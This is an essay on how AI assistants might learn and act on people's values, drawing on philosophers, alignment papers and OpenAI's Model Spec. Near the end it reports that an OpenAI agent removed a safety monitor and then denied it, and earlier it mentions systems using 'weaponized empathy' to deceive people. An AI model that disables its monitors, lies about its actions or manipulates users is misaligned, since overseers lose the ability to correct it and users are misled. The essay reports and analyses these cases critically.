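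Consent is easier to get for a questionnaire than for a conversation. People who answer 57 questions about their values know what they are disclosing, but they can reveal just as much without realizing it while talking about dinner. The participants in the chat study had agreed to take part in research, but some were still unsettled by the results. One said that Day had seemed like a person but "in the background ... Day was taking notes". Seventeen of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

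Agreeing to one use of a profile also doesn't imply agreeing to others. Mara may be happy for her assistant to use her values to choose eggs but object strongly if the supermarket uses the same information to choose her advertisements. The researchers who matched advice to value profiles don't think a change to their method can stop others from using profiles for persuasion. They instead suggest safeguards on how companies use the method, such as telling people when a system has tailored a message to their values.

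Withdrawing consent is technically simple in this design. Each trained add-on represents a value, not a person, so the system stores Mara's values only as a list of 19 numbers, which it can delete. But if the company keeps her conversations, it can build a new profile from them at any time, so she would need to be able to delete those too.

Conversations also involve other people. In *Value Faces*, the language model rates only one person's values but reads both sides of the conversation for context. If Mara lets her assistant learn from her messages, it will also read what her sister wrote to her, and her sister may not have agreed to that.

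## When one person's values should not decide

Suppose the conversations go well and the assistant ends up with an accurate picture of what someone sincerely values. It may seem obvious that it should now act on that picture. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The assistant has learned what a person sincerely values.
2. An aligned assistant acts on what its person sincerely values.
3. So it is right for the assistant to act on those values.

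The conclusion doesn't follow, because Premise 2 only explains what "aligned" means in this proposal, and the word "right" first appears in the conclusion. The argument needs another premise, such as "an assistant ought to do whatever its person sincerely values," which is a moral claim that needs a defense.

In much of everyday life, people are entitled to live by their own standards. An assistant therefore does nothing wrong when it helps Mara cook, dress and spend her evenings by hers, even if her friends think they are silly. But this entitlement covers only decisions that are hers to make.

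### A grudge and a courtyard

Colin's neighbour ran over Colin's dog while looking at his phone, and a court let him off with a small fine. Colin believes the man deserves to suffer more, as a matter of justice. He has thought about it for a year, has his facts right, and takes no pleasure in the idea. He asks his assistant to write anonymously to the man's employer, in whatever terms are most likely to get him sacked.

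On the own-convictions reading, Colin's preference is ethically informed. Better methods of learning his values would only make the assistant more certain that he means it. Both premises are true of him, yet most people would say the assistant should not write the letter. If they are right, the missing premise does not always hold.

The rule also runs into trouble when nobody bears a grudge. Mara wants to keep rescued hens in the courtyard of her building. Another resident, Joan, wants a quiet garden there for her mother, who has dementia. The other residents have left it to the two women's assistants to agree on a plan. With invented numbers, the choices look like this:

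| Plan | Worth to Mara | Worth to Joan | Total | Total if Joan's numbers are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Half each | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Garden only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If each assistant acts only on its own person's values, one will push for hens and the other for a garden, and they cannot both succeed. They could choose the plan with the highest total, but which plan that is depends on the scale of Joan's numbers. It is hens only with her numbers as they stand, and the garden if they are doubled. The assistants can't tell from her conduct which scale is right, because doubling all her numbers and halving β, the reliability of her choices, would predict the same conduct.

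A rule that favours whoever would be worst off selects the half-and-half plan on both scales. But whether to maximize the total or protect the worst-off is a moral question, and Mara and Joan may well disagree about that too.

### Copying values or anchoring them

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) calls this gap in the argument the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore introduced in 1903. In the paper's version, no valid argument leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. For example, "Few people tell the truth, so lying is ethical" is invalid. A survey alone cannot show that lying is right or wrong, however many people it includes.

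They accept that the argument would be valid with the added premise that machines ought to have our values, but they reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and machines that copied the cheating would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others, because they know they will see bad conduct as well as good.

The point about cheating is weaker against an assistant that follows what Mara endorses instead of what she does. The other point is harder to answer, because Mara may be glad to have an assistant with her values but would not want Colin's assistant to have his.

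Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to align a machine. Mimetic alignment imitates something people do that bears on values, such as stating preferences or answering surveys. Anchored alignment bases the machine's behaviour on things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine might be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

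Their example of mimetic alignment going wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians did much better, keeping to the right as they did. But the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" in a jostling New York crowd. The wheelchair's designers made part of the moral judgment themselves when they chose considerate pedestrians for it to learn from. Designers who tell an assistant to learn from Mara's regret rather than her habit are making the same kind of judgment.

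For anchored alignment, Hooker and Kim propose three principles, and they write one of them, the generalization principle, in formal logic. Someone who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe, without contradiction, that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Suppose a person *a* wants a watch on display in a shop (*C*<sub>1</sub>) and can get away with stealing it (*C*<sub>2</sub>), and takes these as reasons to steal it (*A*). The plan is ethical only if

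◇<sub>*a*</sub> P( *C*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) ∧ *C*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x* ( *C*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) ∧ *C*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> *A*(*x*) ) )

Here ∧ means "and", ∀*x* means "for every person *x*", and ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> means that *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. P means that the whole situation is physically possible, and ◇<sub>*a*</sub> means that *a* can rationally believe it. The theft fails the test because if everyone stole watches for these reasons, the shop would install better security, and *a* could no longer get away with it.

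Colin's letter fails too. His reasons for sending it are that his neighbour deserves worse and that an anonymous letter will get the neighbour sacked. If everyone with such a grievance wrote one, employers would soon stop reading them. A plan to play the drums at three in the morning instead would pass, because drums keep a neighbour awake no matter how many other people are drumming.

The autonomy principle would probably stop him, since it forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans, such as a plan to sleep, without their consent. The remaining principle is to maximize total welfare among the plans that pass the other two. Kim and colleagues hold that these principles follow from logical analysis alone, which is plausible for a test of consistency but much less plausible for a rule against interfering with other people.

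Their scheme, which they call hybrid alignment, still uses observation. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic, and other drivers expect this and make room. A machine needs to know the local custom to tell whether pushing in is acceptable there, but it doesn't have to regard the custom as a source of moral truth. An assistant could likewise use Mara's values as facts it needs to treat her well.

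### Principles come from people too

Defenders of learning from people can reply that principles also come from someone's judgment. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists. They warn that intuitions shift with morally irrelevant details, and that ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's. They propose doing without intuitions, but people still have to make choices when they apply the generalization test. Someone must decide how to describe Colin's reasons, and the result may depend on the description. Someone must also decide who counts. The autonomy principle does not protect hens, because they have no action plans, so they matter only if the designers include them in total welfare.

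The same difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' criticism of voting. The Moral Machine, an MIT website, collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. One research team treated such responses as votes and had its system choose the option with the most points. Kim and colleagues object that majorities can be badly wrong, citing a Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. The objection is fair, but if those 77 delegates had written moral principles for a machine, they would probably have included the same exclusion.

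The reply shows that anchoring leaves open who should choose the principles. It also points to a real risk. If a company anchors millions of assistants in a bad principle, its error spreads much further than Colin's does when one assistant copies him. But the reply does not make all values equally good. Although whoever states a principle uses their own judgment, that judgment isn't what makes the principle right. They can give reasons for it, and other people can look for mistakes.

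### Counting everyone and leaving some wishes out

An assistant of the kind Russell proposes would learn about Colin's grudge without adopting it. It would also give weight to the preferences of everyone its actions affect, including Colin's neighbour.

Adding up preferences does not always protect the neighbour. Suppose the letter would reduce the neighbour's well-being by 10, and Colin gains half a unit for every unit the neighbour loses. Colin then gains 5, the total change is 5 − 10 = −5, and the assistant refuses. If three people feel as Colin does, they gain 15 together, so the total change is +5 and the assistant sends the letter.

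Harsanyi saw the problem and proposed in 1977 to exclude antisocial preferences altogether, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His reason was that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. With these preferences excluded, the letter scores −10 no matter how many people want it sent. Russell cautiously supports this in *Human Compatible*, but he also shows how hard it is to know where to stop. He writes a person's overall utility as

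*U* = *w*<sub>self</sub> + *C* × *w*<sub>other</sub> − *E* × (*w*<sub>other</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>) + *P* × (*w*<sub>self</sub> − *w*<sub>other</sub>)

The two *w*s stand for the person's own well-being and someone else's. *C* measures how much the person cares about the other, *E* is envy at being behind, and *P* is pride in being ahead. Collecting the terms gives

*U* = (1 + *E* + *P*) × *w*<sub>self</sub> + (*C* − *E* − *P*) × *w*<sub>other</sub>

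Envy and pride therefore have the same effect as malice. If *C*, *E* and *P* are each 0.2, the other person's well-being gets a weight of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so even a fairly kind person can prefer a colleague to do worse. Designers who excluded every such motive would exclude part of why people want promotions and large houses.

A person's conduct shows only the combined weight of their motives, but Harsanyi's list depends on which motives they have. Colin would say he wants justice and feels no malice. If the assistant excludes every wish for someone to suffer, it also excludes a burglary victim's wish to see the burglar go to prison. To tell malice from a desire for justice, the assistant would need a theory of punishment, which it cannot get from Colin.

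In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued instead that utilitarians should leave out all preferences about how other people fare, including kind ones, because otherwise well-liked people would count more than once. Under this rule, the assistant could exclude Colin's preferences about other people without examining his motives. But if the rule were extended to animals, it would also exclude Mara's concern for hens, and the hens would matter only if the assistant counted their welfare directly.

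An assistant that gave everyone's interests equal weight would be a poor assistant. Russell imagines a household robot that tells its tired owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. An assistant loyal only to its owner would be worse, since it would cheat strangers to save her a few minutes. Designers have to decide how much extra weight to give the owner's interests.

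### Principles that strangers could accept

Gabriel argued in a 2020 paper on AI and values that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the correct moral theory. They might start from what many traditions already support, such as human rights, or they might vote. They might also choose principles without knowing who they would be, behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which resembles Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone. If Colin did not know whether he would be the man with the grudge or the man with the phone, he would have good reason to reject a rule that let assistants carry out private punishments.

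People choose differently in this position. In experiments that Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues published in 2023, participants played a harvesting game in which some players had better plots than others. An AI assistant could either raise the group's total harvest or help whoever had the worst plot. Participants who chose before they knew their own plot were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off player.

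This would favour splitting the courtyard. But it is easier to set aside an interest in a plot of trees than a conviction. Mara and Joan can each imagine not knowing which of the two she is, but before they can judge what is fair, they need to know whether the hens count among those who might do badly. The designer of the procedure has to settle that in advance. Defenders of fair procedures can rightly say that a convention of white delegates deciding whether Black men could vote was not a fair procedure, but to say so they already need a view about who deserves a say.

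### What a good assistant would refuse

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms fit for their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role negotiate its norms. They argue that an assistant serving one person should aim at the ideal of a good assistant rather than satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. One of their reasons is that expected utility theory shows how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable, so a person could be perfectly consistent and still have unacceptable preferences.

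A good human secretary knows an employer's tastes in detail but still refuses to write poison-pen letters. The secretary doesn't need to weigh the victim's unhappiness against the employer's satisfaction, because no decent version of the job includes such letters. On this view, an assistant still needs to know what Mara wants to help her well, but satisfying her preferences is not the only measure of success.

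Roles also deal with loyalty better than counting everyone equally does. Lawyers may argue for their own clients but may not forge evidence. Similarly, Mara's and Joan's assistants could each make the best honest case for their person and then accept the other residents' decision. Mara's assistant can also shop for her without comparing her needs with those of everyone in Somalia.

This is probably the best of the answers for a case like Colin's, but existing roles can be unjust. In Huckleberry Finn's town, a conscientious clerk would have printed notices offering rewards for runaway slaves. An assistant that learned its role by observing such clerks would be doing mimetic alignment again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues guard against this by requiring agreement from all relevant stakeholders, which would have given Jim a say. Hens cannot negotiate, so their treatment would depend on whether anyone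 in the negotiation spoke for them. Li, in a 2026 research brief, also prefers role-based norms worked out among those affected, which leaves the same gap.

There is also a drawback for people like Mara. If a whole society agrees on what a good assistant does, the agreement may leave little room for unusual convictions. It would have to include a norm that assistants respect such convictions within limits, and people would then argue about the limits.

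### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding these negotiations by having a very advanced AI give each person a simulated world that follows their values. Nobody would have to combine Mara's preferences with Joan's, because one could have a courtyard full of hens and the other a silent garden. The proposal assumes that the AI can already learn what an individual values, so it does not help with the difficulties of learning it.

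The worlds would also all depend on physical computers. People would have to divide up the computing power and keep anyone from tampering with the machines, and they could end up arguing over processors as they had over the courtyard.

A deeper problem is that many moral convictions are about the real world. Mara wants actual hens to stop suffering, and a simulation of contented hens does nothing for them. Colin wants his real neighbour to be punished. Punishing a convincing copy would satisfy him only if the AI deceived him about where he was, and if the copy could feel pain, the AI would have created a new victim to please him. Separate worlds work best for differences in taste, which are the differences people need the least help living with.

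### Firm limits in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies whose assistants are already in use cannot wait for philosophers to agree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, put users' autonomy first among its general principles, as far as was "safe and feasible". On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

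Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is close to serving a person's values, but it operates inside a ranking of rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, lists five levels:

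| Level | Who can override or change it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, but not developers or users |
| Developer | Developers who build products on the model |
| User | Users, if they say so explicitly |
| Guideline | Users, even without saying so, if the context makes their wishes clear |

OpenAI tries to keep the number of firm rules small. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes them as mostly prohibitions against contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the ranking. The October version of the Model Spec adds a root-level principle that the model must cooperate with authorized people who monitor, correct or stop it, even when it is sure it is right.

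According to the March article, OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It also doesn't expect smarter models to settle such questions, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about ethics. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and it breaks the rules if it dwells on whether such a company is ethically justified.

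This makes Colin's letter a harder case than it first appears. If he wants to make false accusations, the rule against breaking the law may well rule the letter out. But his neighbour was convicted, and a truthful letter might break no law and cause no physical injury. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects on other people that go beyond accepted social norms. OpenAI moved that principle from the root level to the user level in October, so a user can now explicitly override it. The neighbour's dismissal would also be Colin's goal rather than a side effect. The value of care, which includes attention to those affected, gives GPT a reason to object, but these rules do not settle whether GPT should refuse.

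In a related complaint, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what GPT should do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI treated "love humanity" as a matter of style and removed it.

The document gives clearer guidance on conflicts within one person. It warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. GPT should consider how someone might respond to new information or a chance to think, and it can raise such points before they send an angry email, for example. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

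In another example, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. GPT breaks the rules if it either places the order without asking or refuses outright. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little. On the evening when Mara is tired and cancels the free-range eggs, an assistant that followed this example would remind her of the conviction she told it about, ask her the same question, and leave the decision to her.

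OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Even a model that followed every rule would be following limits a company chose. OpenAI invites public criticism and has changed the document in response, so outsiders have some influence. But its staff write the rules and approve the final text, and Colin's neighbour, who has the most to lose from the letter, may never have heard of the document.
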